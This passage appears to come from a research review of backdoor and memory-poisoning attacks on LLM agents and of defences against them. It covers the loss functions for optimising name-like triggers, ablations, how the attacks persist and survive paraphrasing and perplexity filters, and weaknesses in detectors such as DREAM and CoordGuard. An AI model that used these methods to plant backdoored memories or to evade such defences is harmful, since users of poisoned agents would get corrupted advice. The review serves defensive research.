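Let $T(x,s)$ be a sentence that ties the trigger $x$ to some text $s$. In the attack itself, $s$ is the payload. During the search, it is one of $n$ ordinary texts $s_1,\dots,s_n$. The first loss uses a public model that labels the names in a text:

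$$L_{\mathrm{name}}(x)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\log p\big(t\text{ is part of a name}\mid T(x,s_i)\big)$$

Here $|x|$ is the number of tokens in the trigger. The loss is low when the model confidently labels every token as part of, say, a place name.

A second loss pulls the embeddings of the sentences into a compact cluster. It is nearly the same as AgentPoison's compactness loss, except that it squares the distances. The third loss keeps the cluster away from genuine records, using $N$ cluster centres $c_1,\dots,c_N$ and a margin $\delta$:

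$$L_{\mathrm{iso}}(x)=\frac{1}{nN}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\ \delta-\lVert E(T(x,s_i))-c_k\rVert\big)$$

The margin corrects a weakness in AgentPoison's uniqueness loss, which rewards a large average distance. Suppose there are two centres and $\delta=1$. One trigger places a sentence at distances 0.2 and 1.8 from the centres, and another places it at 1.0 from both. The average distance is the same, so AgentPoison's loss is the same for both triggers. With the margin, the first trigger has a loss of 0.4 and the second a loss of 0. The first is riskier for the attacker, because ordinary queries near the closer centre might retrieve the poisoned record.

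None of these losses includes $W$. The search never runs a memory system and relies on the assumption that a name-like trigger will survive one. In MemMorph, Zhang and colleagues test survival more directly by running a local copy of the memory system and measuring how well each record still works after rewriting. This requires knowing which system the victim uses.

### Results and ablation

MemPoison's end-to-end success rate was 89–90% on A-Mem, 77–83% on LangMem and 91–95% on Mem0. Benign accuracy stayed within four points of the unattacked agents', about the difference chance would produce with 100 questions. Wang and colleagues computed the trigger only on texts from LongMemEval, the dataset behind the personal assistant, but it also worked on medical and financial questions.

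They then removed one component at a time. The table gives end-to-end success on Mem0.

| Version | Personal assistant | Medical agent | Financial agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95% | 94% | 91% |
| Without the tying sentence | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Without the name loss | 68% | 36% | 62% |
| Without the cluster loss | 54% | 30% | 21% |
| Without the isolation loss | 75% | 62% | 32% |

The tying sentence matters most. Without it, the optimised trigger never succeeded on Mem0 or LangMem, and succeeded in only 10% to 18% of cases on A-Mem. The version without the name loss, which is close to AgentPoison's retrieval objective plus a tying sentence, succeeded in 36% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 2% for AgentPoison itself. Much of AgentPoison's failure therefore seems to come from how the trigger and payload were joined, which an attacker can change without using gradients.

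The trigger search still helps a great deal when only the top record counts, but it helps retrieval less when the agent retrieves a longer list. With five poisoned records in memory, retrieval success approached 100% for every method as the list grew, even for a trigger made of random name tokens. But the random trigger's end-to-end success peaked at a list length of about five and fell once longer lists brought in genuine records, while MemPoison's stayed at 100%.

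Three-token triggers worked best. The memory system stored single-token triggers reliably, but queries rarely retrieved them. It was more likely to paraphrase or shorten triggers of four or five tokens. A one-token trigger did reach 79% retrieval success for AgentPoison's driving agent, but in that case the memory did not rewrite triggers and contained many more poisoned entries.

### Persistence

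A selective memory keeps changing after the attack, as it merges related records, updates old ones and forgets those that seem unimportant. Wang and colleagues planted a poisoned record, ran up to 40 rounds of harmless dialogue and tested each of these processes separately. After 40 rounds, the attack's end-to-end success rate was 92% with merging, 95% with updating and 90% with forgetting.

Merging also lowered benign accuracy, from 93% after 10 rounds to 81% after 40. Wang and colleagues attribute this to details that get lost or distorted in repeated summaries. They are probably right, but confirming it would require putting an unpoisoned memory through the same 40 rounds, and the table has no such comparison. Forty rounds is also a short test for an assistant that someone may use for years.

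MemPoison's single poisoned record ranked first for more than 95% of triggered queries as the memory grew from 1,000 to 7,000 genuine records. MemMorph's attack weakened much more, falling to 43.1% success as the memory grew from 300 to 2,000 genuine records. MemMorph's records have no trigger, so they compete with every genuine record on the same topic, whereas MemPoison's trigger moves the query to a region of the embedding space with few genuine records.

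### The Hermes case study

In the experiments above, the agent's language model only answered questions. In Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, the model that answers questions also decides what to store in memory. Wang and colleagues planted a harmful medical recommendation through the agent's normal chat interface, then started a new session and asked medical questions that contained the trigger.

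The attack succeeded every time with Qwen3-max, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, in 96% of cases with GPT-4o and in 84% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but in only 12% with Claude Opus 4.6. Four models appeared in both sets of experiments. The last column, calculated from the published figures, divides end-to-end success on Hermes by storage success.

| Model | End-to-end, model only answers | Stored on Hermes | End-to-end on Hermes | Took effect once stored |
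|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 83% | 71% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 20% | 12% | 60% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that safety alignment, the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, may help more when a model decides what to store than when it answers from what it has stored. The figures for Claude mostly fit this. When Claude only answered, the attack worked 96% of the time if the record was in memory. At that rate, storing 20% of the attempts on Hermes would have led to 19% success. Claude's refusal to store records therefore accounts for most of the drop in success from 88% to 12%, but Claude was also more resistant to the records it did store, as the attack worked on only 60% of them. The paper does not report the number of trials on Hermes, so the 60% may rest on very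 few cases.

The two experiments differ in more than the model's role. Alignment can't explain why success rose for Qwen3-max and Kimi K2.5 on Hermes. One reason may be how Hermes reads its memory. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), it copies its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, with no separate retrieval step. If so, the poisoned record would be in the prompt with or without the trigger, and the trigger's position in embedding space would make no difference. Wang and colleagues report no results for Hermes on questions without the trigger. The case study is therefore good evidence that a poisoned record can enter a real agent's memory and change its answers, but it doesn't test whether the backdoor stays hidden.

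### Does alignment help more at writing?

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured the two stages separately in a larger experiment. Assistants read documents written to make them store a false memory about the user. The attack used no trigger, and a pair of language models wrote its text without using gradients. Of the 700 false memories, 500 concerned preferences, beliefs and conversation, and 200 concerned actions such as tool use.

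For the second stage, the researchers placed false memories in the store themselves, so that even models that had rejected most of them were fully tested. The table shows how often each model stored a false memory when it managed its own memory, and how often it later acted on one that was in its context during a related task.

| Model | Conversation: stored | Conversation: used | Actions: stored | Actions: used |
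|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 42% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 54% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 69% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 83% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 85% | 88.5% | 80% |

For actions, Claude follows the pattern that Wang and colleagues describe, resisting false memories more when storing them than when using them. It stored 6.5% of them, a tenth of the next lowest rate, but acted on 60% of those placed in its context. For conversation, GPT-5.4 did the reverse, storing nearly all the false memories but using less than half. Stronger resistance to storing false memories may therefore be specific to Claude models and harmful actions, rather than a general effect of alignment.

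The software around the model also matters. Pulipaka and colleagues ran models with other providers' prompts and memory tools, and GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories in a set-up modelled on Claude's or Gemini's. Claude stayed comparatively resistant to false memories about actions even in more permissive set-ups, which suggests that its training helps. It also had the lowest storage rates when a separate program managed the memory, at 13.6% for conversation and 5.5% for actions. That program read the whole exchange, so Claude's replies may have cast doubt on the document. In live tests on Claude's web interface, however, 24 of 25 attacks stored a false memory. The testers chose these from attacks that had already worked, so this rate is not typical.

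Dash and colleagues compared two open-source agents, Hermes and OpenClaw, running the same model. With GPT-OSS-120B and handwritten attacks, Hermes stored 66.7% of the malicious instructions, and 64.7% of the stored ones affected a later session. The figures for OpenClaw were 34.3% and 17.4%. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging gives an overall success rate of about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw. OpenClaw is more cautious about what it stores, and it retrieves memories only when it calls a search tool. This eightfold difference with the same model shows that alignment is only one of several things that decide whether a poisoned record is stored and takes effect.

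### Poisoning memory while it forms

MemPoison has to get a false statement past the memory system. Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, show that the process of forming memories can itself mislead an agent, even when every experience it learns from is true. Their benchmark covers five kinds of interference:

- writing false content directly into memory;
- replacing some of the agent's experiences with fabricated ones;
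- presenting true experiences so that a rule seems to apply more widely than it does;
- choosing which true experiences the memory keeps;
- changing the order in which the memory processes them.

The benchmark has 1,016 cases, each with a clean and a poisoned version. An attack counts only on questions the agent answers correctly both with no memory and with the clean memory. All six models tested were vulnerable to all five kinds of attack. On multiple-choice questions, the average attack success rate ranged from 35% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 84% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. These averages don't show which models are safer, because each model has its own set of eligible questions.

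Perhaps the most surprising result is that order alone affected behaviour. DeepSeek-V4-Flash behaved correctly in 77.5% of cases when it processed the experiences in random orders, but in only 42.1% when the attacker chose the order. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 83.5% and 62.4%. Selection had a larger effect. DeepSeek behaved correctly in 96.2% of cases when its memory was formed from all the available experiences, but in only 28.8% when the attacker chose which ones to keep. Checking each experience for accuracy would not reveal either manipulation.

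Rewriting can also make a doubtful claim look more certain. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment called PASB in which agents' stored notes sometimes expressed a user's claim more confidently than the user had. Editing the notes made the agents rely on the claim less.

MemForm does not show that an outsider could carry out these attacks. An attacker who writes a web page or joins a chat may have little control over which experiences an agent keeps or the order in which it processes them. Pan and colleagues tested only two implementations of one kind of memory, which stores general policies, and found that the effect of ordering depends on how the memory updates. None of the five defences they tried on DeepSeek-V4-Flash lowered average attack success by more than 8.2 percentage points.

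MemForm used no computed triggers, so it isn't a replication of MemPoison, and no other group appears to have published one. Pan and colleagues cite a different paper called MemPoison, by Gao and colleagues, but it is about persistent corruption in agent memory. MemMorph provides some independent support for the finding that selective memory breaks up computed text, but MemPoison's own success rates of 77% to 95% come from only one group.

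## Stealth in the text: perplexity filters and paraphrasing

Selective memory rewrites text to keep it short, which happened to stop most AgentPoison attacks. A defender can also target the text deliberately, by rejecting anything that reads oddly or by rewording everything before the agent uses it. Both defences act on wording, which is only one of the possible signs of a trigger.

### Four senses of stealth

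Papers on these attacks use "stealthy" in at least four senses:

- The wording is fluent, so a person or a language model that reads the text finds nothing odd.
- The poisoned entries are few, so an auditor who samples the memory will probably miss them. A random sample of 100 records from the driving agent's memory has about an 8% chance of including one of the 20 poisoned entries.
- Benign accuracy stays the same, so ordinary tests show no fault.
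- The poisoned entries have an inconspicuous position among the embeddings, so a plot or a distance measure shows no unusual group.

On the driving agent, AgentPoison is stealthy in the first three senses. Its triggered queries have an average perplexity of only 14.8, its entries make up less than 0.1% of the memory, and it lowers benign accuracy by half a point. But it is not stealthy in the fourth sense, because its search pushes triggered texts into a tight cluster away from genuine records. Wang and colleagues found that MemPoison's triggered texts also form such a cluster.

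The attacker can't easily fix this, because the third kind of stealth partly depends on the absence of the fourth. Ordinary queries retrieve genuine records because the poisoned ones are far away. If the attacker moved the poisoned records among the genuine ones, ordinary queries would start to retrieve them, as happened with MINJA's handwritten records. The next section covers detectors that look for unusual positions, which text filters ignore.

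### What a perplexity filter measures

To compute perplexity, a language model reads a text of $T$ tokens and gives each token $w_i$ a probability based on the tokens before it. The perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. Suppose a ten-token question has this perplexity and an attacker adds two tokens with a probability of 1/10,000 each. In base 10, the average negative logarithm rises from 1 to (10 + 8)/12 = 1.5, so the perplexity rises to $10^{1.5}$, or about 32. Adding the same two tokens to a forty-token description raises it only to about 14. (A real trigger also makes the words after it harder to predict, which the example ignores.)

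A perplexity filter rejects any text whose perplexity exceeds a threshold $\theta$. With a threshold of 20, the filter would catch the trigger in the short question but miss it in the long description.

The expression inside the exponential is AgentPoison's coherence loss, so

$$\mathrm{PPL}\le\theta\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad L_{\mathrm{coh}}\le\log\theta$$

A limit on the coherence loss is therefore a perplexity filter that the attacker applies before the defender does, discarding the triggers that fail. The actual search sets no fixed limit, so its triggers are more likely to pass the defender's filter but not certain to. The two filters also match exactly only if the defender scores text with GPT-2, as the attacker does. A different model would give different scores, though text with low perplexity under one model probably has fairly low perplexity under another.

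In the ablation by Chen and colleagues, the coherence loss lowered the average perplexity of the question-answering agent's triggered queries only from 81.8 to 76.6, a much smaller drop than for the other two agents.

### AgentPoison's own tests

Chen and colleagues tested their attack against a perplexity filter on incoming queries and against paraphrasing, in which a language model rewords the whole query before the agent uses it. The table gives end-to-end success. The undefended figures come from the main results with GPT-3.5 and the contrastively trained retriever, and the defended runs presumably used the same setup.

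| Agent | Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | GCG | 37.8% | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| Driving | BadChain | 44.0% | 43.0% | 36.9% |
| Driving | AgentPoison | 56.8% | 47.2% | 50.0% |
| Question answering | GCG | 38.4% | 24.0% | 28.0% |
| Question answering | BadChain | 52.9% | 42.0% | 36.0% |
| Question answering | AgentPoison | 58.6% | 61.2% | 62.0% |

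On the driving agent, the perplexity filter stopped most attacks that used GCG's gibberish triggers but had almost no effect on BadChain, whose trigger is written by a language model. AgentPoison lost about ten points under the filter and seven under paraphrasing. The paper's list of settings doesn't include the filter's threshold, so it is hard to judge whether a stricter filter would have stopped more attacks without rejecting too many harmless inputs.

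The GCG result suggests that the backdoor may cause more of the harm in attacks on the driving agent than the earlier estimate implied. By that estimate, about 31% of attacks would end in harm even if the backdoor never worked, possibly through ordinary planning error. But paraphrasing cut GCG's rate to 13.2%, and a paraphraser has no obvious way to correct planning errors. If Chen and colleagues scored harm the same way in both tests, ordinary error accounts for at most 13 points.

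AgentPoison's defended results for the question-answering agent show that the attack can still work under perplexity filtering and paraphrasing, but not how much either defence weakened it. Under paraphrasing, the agent retrieved only poisoned records for 94.4% of triggered queries, compared with 58.4% to 66.7% in the main undefended results. Those undefended results are probably the wrong baseline, because the defended runs evidently used a different configuration, perhaps with more poisoned entries or fewer retrieved records.

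### Rewording the trigger and rewording the query

The main text of the AgentPoison paper describes the attack as resilient to both defences but gives defended results for only two agents. The appendix adds the health-record agent, where paraphrasing cut end-to-end success from 58.3% to 17.0% and retrieval success from 98.9% to 34.0%. With 100 queries, the sampling error is about four or five points, so chance can't explain the drops. Benign accuracy was 75.1%, slightly higher than without the defence.

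In separate tests, Chen and colleagues altered the trigger but not the poisoned entries. They used GPT-3.5 to insert three random letters, insert one word, or reword the trigger while keeping its meaning. Each cell gives retrieval success followed by end-to-end success, and the last row repeats the results for the paraphrasing defence for comparison.

| Change to the query | Driving | Health records |
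|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% / 56.8% | 98.9% / 58.3% |
| Three random letters in the trigger | 46.9% / 45.0% | 90.3% / 53.8% |
| One extra word in the trigger | 78.4% / 52.5% | 93.0% / 57.2% |
| Trigger reworded | 66.0% / 49.7% | 85.1% / 50.0% |
| Whole query reworded | 78.4% / 50.0% | 34.0% / 17.0% |

The triggers tolerate small changes fairly well. Random letters did the most damage on the driving agent, where retrieval fell from 80.0% to 46.9%, so a typing error could sometimes disable the attack. Chen and colleagues note that a few letters can change more than three tokens. The same tests on the question-answering agent are hard to interpret, because its accuracy on queries without a trigger also fell, from 65.7% to about 50%. Changing the trigger can't affect queries that don't contain it, so these tests must also have used a different configuration.

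For the health-record agent, rewording the trigger alone left retrieval at 85.1%, but rewording the whole query cut it to 34.0%. A model rewording only the trigger has to preserve its meaning, while one rewording the whole query can drop the trigger if it seems irrelevant. The health-record trigger is two words unrelated to each other or to a question about patients, so it is easy to leave out. Rewording the whole query barely affected retrieval for the driving agent, whose trigger reads like clumsy road-safety advice and fits a description of traffic.

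The first kind of test therefore overstates how well a trigger survives paraphrasing, because it assumes that some version of the trigger remains.

### Paraphrasing on both sides

Wang and colleagues tested a stricter form of paraphrasing, in which a language model reworded each entry before storage and each query before retrieval. They repeated the test with four paraphrasing models and kept GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model.

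| Attack | End-to-end success | Benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 0% with all four | 76–84% |
| MemPoison's trigger without the tying sentence | 0–4% | 77–82% |
| MINJA | 27–30% | 52–64% |
| MemPoison | 77–89% | 76–82% |

Paraphrasing with GPT-4o-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly reduced MemPoison's success rate, and the attack still succeeded in 77% of cases with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus. As with selective memory, the name-like trigger almost never worked without the tying sentence. That sentence makes a claim about the trigger, so a faithful paraphrase has to include the trigger.

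This defence may also make agents less accurate on ordinary questions, because rewording can blur details that later questions depend on. Agents answered 86% to 94% of these questions correctly without an attack or a defence, compared with 76% to 84% with the defence under every attack except MINJA. The paper doesn't identify the agent and memory system used in the defence tests, so the exact loss is uncertain.

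### The price of a strict threshold

Wang and colleagues also applied a GPT-2 perplexity filter to each entry before storing it. Each cell gives end-to-end success, then benign accuracy.

| Attack | Threshold 75 | Threshold 100 | Threshold 150 | Threshold 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 0% / 75% | 0% / 79% | 17% / 81% | 39% / 89% |
| MemPoison's trigger without the tying sentence | 0% / 72% | 19% / 75% | 55% / 84% | 59% / 88% |
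| MINJA | 4% / 68% | 8% / 72% | 28% / 65% | 36% / 62% |
| MemPoison | 40% / 71% | 66% / 78% | 87% / 85% | 88% / 86% |

A threshold of 100 stopped AgentPoison completely, but benign accuracy was ten points lower than at a threshold of 200. The filter also discards genuine records with unusual wording, leaving the agent without facts it needs. Even the strictest threshold let MemPoison succeed in 40% of cases, and accuracy was 15 points lower than at the loosest. The table shows only the filter's effect on answers, not its false positive rate (the share of harmless records it flags), which would measure these mistaken removals directly.

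MemPoison passes the filter more often than AgentPoison, even though only AgentPoison's search includes a term for fluency. The difference comes largely from MemPoison's tying sentence. GPT-4 wrote it in ordinary prose, which lowers the average perplexity of the whole entry. At a threshold of 100, the same trigger succeeded in 66% of cases with the sentence and 19% without it. An attacker can therefore gain more from adding a well-written sentence than from penalising individual tokens.

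These tests probably used a memory that stores text word for word, because AgentPoison succeeded in 39% of cases at the loosest threshold, but in at most 31% on any selective memory without a filter. The gap is wider for the trigger without the tying sentence, which succeeded in 59% of cases in these tests and in at most 18% on selective memory. If so, paraphrasing in the earlier test had the same effect as a selective memory, and AgentPoison's fall to zero reflects the same weakness in a different setting.

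### Why the two groups disagree

Chen and colleagues report that either defence lowers AgentPoison's success against the driving agent by only a few points, while Wang and colleagues report that both can reduce it to zero. Differences between the tests explain most of this conflict.

The two groups filtered different texts. Chen and colleagues measured the perplexity of queries, and the driving agent's queries are long descriptions that dilute a six-token trigger. Their average perplexity of 14.8 would pass all four thresholds that Wang and colleagues tried. The average triggered query for the question-answering agent, at 76.6, would narrowly fail the strictest threshold, and the average for health records, at 505, would fail all four. But a defender can't just copy a threshold from one agent to another. Short medical questions may have high perplexity even without a trigger, so a threshold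 of 200 might block many of a hospital's ordinary queries.

The groups also paraphrased in different places. When the defender rewords only the query, the poisoned keys still contain the exact trigger, and a rough match may be enough to retrieve them. When the defender rewords both the query and the stored keys, the trigger has to survive twice, and the two new versions still have to match. If it had an independent 60% chance of surviving each time, it would survive both only 36% of the time. Losing the trigger from storage is also worse for the attacker than losing it from a query, because removing it from the only poisoned entry stops every attack instead of one. Wang and colleagues normally planted one entry, whereas Chen and colleagues planted 20 on the driving agent.

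Each group also had an interest in its result. AgentPoison argues that its attack evades defences, and reports its worst result only in an appendix. MemPoison argues that earlier attacks fail, and tests its own adaptation of AgentPoison. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but they make tests by other groups more valuable.

### Independent measurements

Zhang and colleagues tested both defences against AgentPoison in their benchmark of poisoning attacks on retrieval. Several of them had developed another attack in the benchmark, CorruptRAG, but they did not develop AgentPoison or MemPoison. They adapted AgentPoison by joining its optimised trigger to an instruction that makes the model refuse to answer. Without a defence, the attack caused refusals on 99% of triggered queries on Natural Questions. The rate fell to 48% when GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the queries but not the stored texts.

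This was by far the largest effect of paraphrasing on any of the 13 attacks. The effect falls between the small losses on the driving agent and the complete failure that Wang and colleagues found, as expected when only one side is reworded. But correct answers recovered only to 44%, compared with 97% without an attack. The defence itself may have caused some of the remaining refusals. Without a defence, Phantom's passages were never retrieved and so caused no refusals, but after paraphrasing, 30% of its triggered queries were refused. Rewording a question that contains an odd phrase may sometimes make it impossible to answer.

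The perplexity filter was ineffective in this benchmark, and AgentPoison caused refusals on 100% of queries with the filter in place. Zhang and colleagues used Llama 2 to score every text in the knowledge base. They attribute the failure to the variety of sources, which makes it hard to find one threshold that separates poisoned texts from genuine ones. Size adds to the problem, because a false positive rate of just 1% would remove roughly 27,000 genuine texts from the Natural Questions collection, which has about 2.7 million. The instruction attached to the trigger is also plain prose, which lowers the poisoned text's average perplexity.

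The two studies of filters on stored text therefore reach opposite conclusions about AgentPoison, and both may be right for their own data. A strict threshold can work in a small memory of similar records if the owner accepts losing some of them, but the same threshold could remove too much from a large and varied collection.

### Text that needs no odd phrase

Attacks written in plain language give both defences little to detect or disrupt. A good paraphrase keeps a text's meaning, including any harmful instruction. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks and defences on agents in ten scenarios, such as finance and e-commerce, using 13 language models. An attack succeeded if the agent used a tool of the attacker's choice. Paraphrasing cut the average success rate of direct prompt injection, in which the attacker adds instructions to the user's prompt,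 from 78.4% to 56.9%, but with GPT-4o the rate rose from 55.5% to 62.5%.

A second defence in the same benchmark did better, although it only cut the average attack success rate to 44.5%. It also rewrites the prompt, but it instructs the rewriting model to keep the result secure and relevant to the task. The improvement suggests that rewriting works better when the model can check the content as well as change the words.

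*Agent Security Bench* tests perplexity detection against its memory attack, which plants poisoned plans without a gradient search or access to the retriever's parameters. The attack's average success rate was 7.9%, ranging from 1.9% to 25.7% across language models. Fluent text is easy to write, but it may rarely be retrieved or followed without an optimised trigger. Comparing this rate with AgentPoison's results does not show how much optimisation adds, because the two sets of experiments use different agents, tools and definitions of success.

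Which defence works therefore depends on how the trigger fits into the surrounding text. A perplexity filter is useful against gibberish triggers, such as GCG's, in short inputs, but becomes weaker as the surrounding text gets longer or more varied. Paraphrasing works against words that have no role in the sentence, especially if the defender rewords both queries and stored entries. It removed AgentPoison's trigger from most health-record queries because the trigger had no role in them, but it did not remove the road-safety phrase from descriptions of traffic.

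Neither perplexity filtering nor paraphrasing reliably stops a trigger that looks like a name and is the subject of a sensible sentence. A defender could have the paraphraser delete or replace unfamiliar names, which would probably break MemPoison. But this would also remove names that an agent in a hospital or a bank needs to remember, because many patients, drugs and companies have names that are unfamiliar to a language model.

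## Defences inside the memory: geometry, consensus and guarantees

A defender who can't recognise a poisoned entry by its wording can look at where its embedding lies or at what it makes the agent do. Either way, poisoned entries are so rare that small error rates matter. Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned entries and has a false positive rate of 5%. In the driving agent's memory of 23,000 records, 20 of them poisoned, it raises 18 true alarms and about 1,149 false ones. If $\pi$ is the poison rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are true is

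$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

which is 1.5% here. For half of the alarms to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08%. Proving that a detector is this good takes a large test. If it flags none of $n$ harmless records, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence), so the defender would need nearly 4,000 harmless records without a single false alarm.

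The harm from a false alarm depends on what the defender does next. Deleting all 1,167 flagged records would remove 5% of the driving agent's experiences, and it might drive just as well without them. Deleting 5% of a hospital's records would be harder to justify. The two poisoned entries that the detector missed may matter more than the false alarms, because the driving agent often retrieved a poisoned entry even when its memory held only one.

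### DREAM: adding noise to the records

AgentPoison's poisoned entries are retrieved because their embeddings form a tight cluster, but that cluster might also make them easier to detect. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, propose a defence called DREAM that looks for records with abnormal embeddings and gradually lowers their weights. The retriever multiplies each record's cosine similarity by its weight, which lies between 0 and 1, so a record with a weight near 0 stays in memory but no longer reaches the prompt.

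DREAM adds random noise to a record's embedding $v$ to get $\tilde v$. It then compares $\tilde v$ with the original and with $\bar v$, the average of all embeddings in the memory. With $s=\cos(\tilde v,v)$ and $u=\cos(\tilde v,\bar v)$, the record's score is

$$R=s+\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-u)/\tau}}+e^{\kappa(s-1)}$$

where $\tau=0.05$ and $\kappa=2$. Liu and colleagues call the three terms geometric stability, retrieval competitiveness and semantic coherence. A record is suspicious if its score is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the mean. Suspicious records lose weight over repeated rounds, while records that pass and have a history of successful use regain it.

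The score has three named terms but only two inputs. Stability and coherence both depend on $s$ alone, and coherence rises whenever $s$ does. They therefore rank the records identically, and any cut-off on one is equivalent to a cut-off on the other. Liu and colleagues report that poisoned and genuine records overlap heavily on stability but differ more clearly on coherence. The change of scale may make the difference look clearer on a plot, but coherence can't separate the records any better than stability does.

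It is also unclear why $s$ should reveal poisoning. The noise is equally strong in all directions, so its effect depends on how long the embedding is and not on where it points. For an embedding with $d$ numbers and length $\ell$, and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on each number,

$$s\approx\frac{\ell}{\sqrt{\ell^2+d\sigma^2}}$$

With $\sigma=0.05$, the value used for the health-record agent, every 768-dimensional embedding of length 1 has an $s$ of about 0.59, whether or not it is poisoned.

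The competitiveness term does depend on position, but it seems to favour poisoned records. Suppose a genuine record has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the memory's average and a poisoned one has 0.3. After the noise, $u$ is about 0.53 for the genuine record and 0.18 for the poisoned one. Their competitiveness terms are then 0.76 and 1.00, and their total scores are 1.78 and 2.02. The poisoned record is rated healthier because it is farther from the average.

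Yet poisoned records scored lower than genuine ones throughout the published runs. Embedding length may explain the difference. If the encoder does not rescale its embeddings and the poisoned ones are shorter, they will have a lower $s$. Ranking the records by embedding length alone would test this. In a very small memory, the poisoned entries could also pull the average towards themselves.

Another problem is that the relative cut-off flags records even in a clean memory. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 21% of records fall below the cut-off in each round, or nearly 4,900 in the driving agent's memory. DREAM relies on the history of use to restore the good records, but the published rule makes this difficult. A successful task adds one unit of credit, split among the retrieved records, and a record regains weight only if its running average of credit is above 0.5. If four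 records split the credit equally, each record's average would settle at 0.25 even if every task succeeded.

### What DREAM achieved

DREAM is one of the few defences of this kind that have been tested directly against AgentPoison. Liu and colleagues tested it with the health-record agent on two hospital datasets, eICU and MIMIC-III, and with the question-answering agent on StrategyQA. By default they planted four poisoned entries. The table shows end-to-end success with the DPR retriever. The LLM auditor is a language model that cleans the retrieved text, and A-MemGuard is a consensus defence described below.

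| Data | Agent's model | No defence | LLM auditor | A-MemGuard | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 100% | 65.2% | 2.1% |
| eICU | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.5% | 47.1% | 11.8% | 3.7% |
| MIMIC-III | GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 37.6% | 12.1% | 0% |
| MIMIC-III | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% | 2.4% | 3.6% | 0% |
| StrategyQA | GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% | 21.5% | 7.0% | 0% |
| StrategyQA | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 65.5% | 62.0% | 3.5% |

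Liu and colleagues claim that their defence cuts the success of backdoor attacks by over 95%, and five of these six settings support that. Their other results make the finding less convincing. On eICU, the attack succeeded 2.1% of the time with the competitiveness term alone, 3.7% with the stability term alone, and 77.0% with both. Attack success also varied erratically with the base rate at which weights decay, from 2.1% at a rate of 0.6 to 98.9% at 0.7 and 0.8, then 0.5% at 0.9. The paper states that all results were averaged over several trials, but jumps like these look more like single runs in which the defence either suppressed the planted records or missed them.

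Benign accuracy also rose by more than removing a few poisoned records can explain. For question answering with GPT-5.4-mini, it rose from 26.2% without a defence to 61.2% with DREAM. In the original AgentPoison experiments, the attack lowered this agent's accuracy by less than two points on average, so removing the poison should restore very little. The choice of settings may explain part of the gain. The headline result uses the best noise level, 0.30, while accuracy was only 46.4% at 0.25 and 42.8% at 0.35. Giving more weight to useful records could also raise accuracy, with or without an attack.

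DREAM lost its lead over other defences in one of the tests with the REALM retriever, which used GPT-5.4-mini on StrategyQA. Attack success was 2.0% and benign accuracy was 36.5% with DREAM, compared with 1.0% and 42.5% with a perplexity filter, and 1.5% and 50.5% with a small text classifier.

### Groups among the retrieved records

A defence can also examine only the records retrieved for one query and look for a suspiciously close group. CoordGuard and GuardRAG do this for RAG systems. They address coordinated false passages that support the same wrong answer, and their main experiments use queries without a trigger.

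CoordGuard comes from Li, Guo and Xu (2027), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*. For each pair of retrieved passages, it calculates

$$W_{ij}=\cos(p_i,p_j)\cdot\min\big(\cos(q,p_i),\cos(q,p_j)\big)$$

so a pair scores highly only if its passages resemble each other and both are close to the query. CoordGuard then measures how far each score is above the median pair and links the pairs that stand out. Linked passages form groups, and a further score based on similarity, relevance and size picks the most suspicious one. In one mode CoordGuard always removes this group. In the other, it does so only if the group's score is unusually high compared with scores from clean queries.

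Li and colleagues had a language model write three false passages for each of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions. The system retrieved five passages per question, including at least one false passage for 94.1% of the questions. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 57.6% of these exposed questions. Always removing the suspicious group cut this to 16.7%, but accuracy on clean questions fell from 32.8% to 19.2% because the defence also removed passages from about 90% of them. With a stricter threshold, clean accuracy was 31.5% and attack success was 33.1%. True passages that describe the same fact also resemble each other, so groups of true and false passages overlap in how similar their members are.

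Base rates matter for queries as well as records. In one setting, CoordGuard intervened on 51% of attacked queries and 10% of clean ones. At those rates, if one query in 1,000 were attacked, it would intervene correctly on 51 of every 100,000 queries and mistakenly on 9,990.

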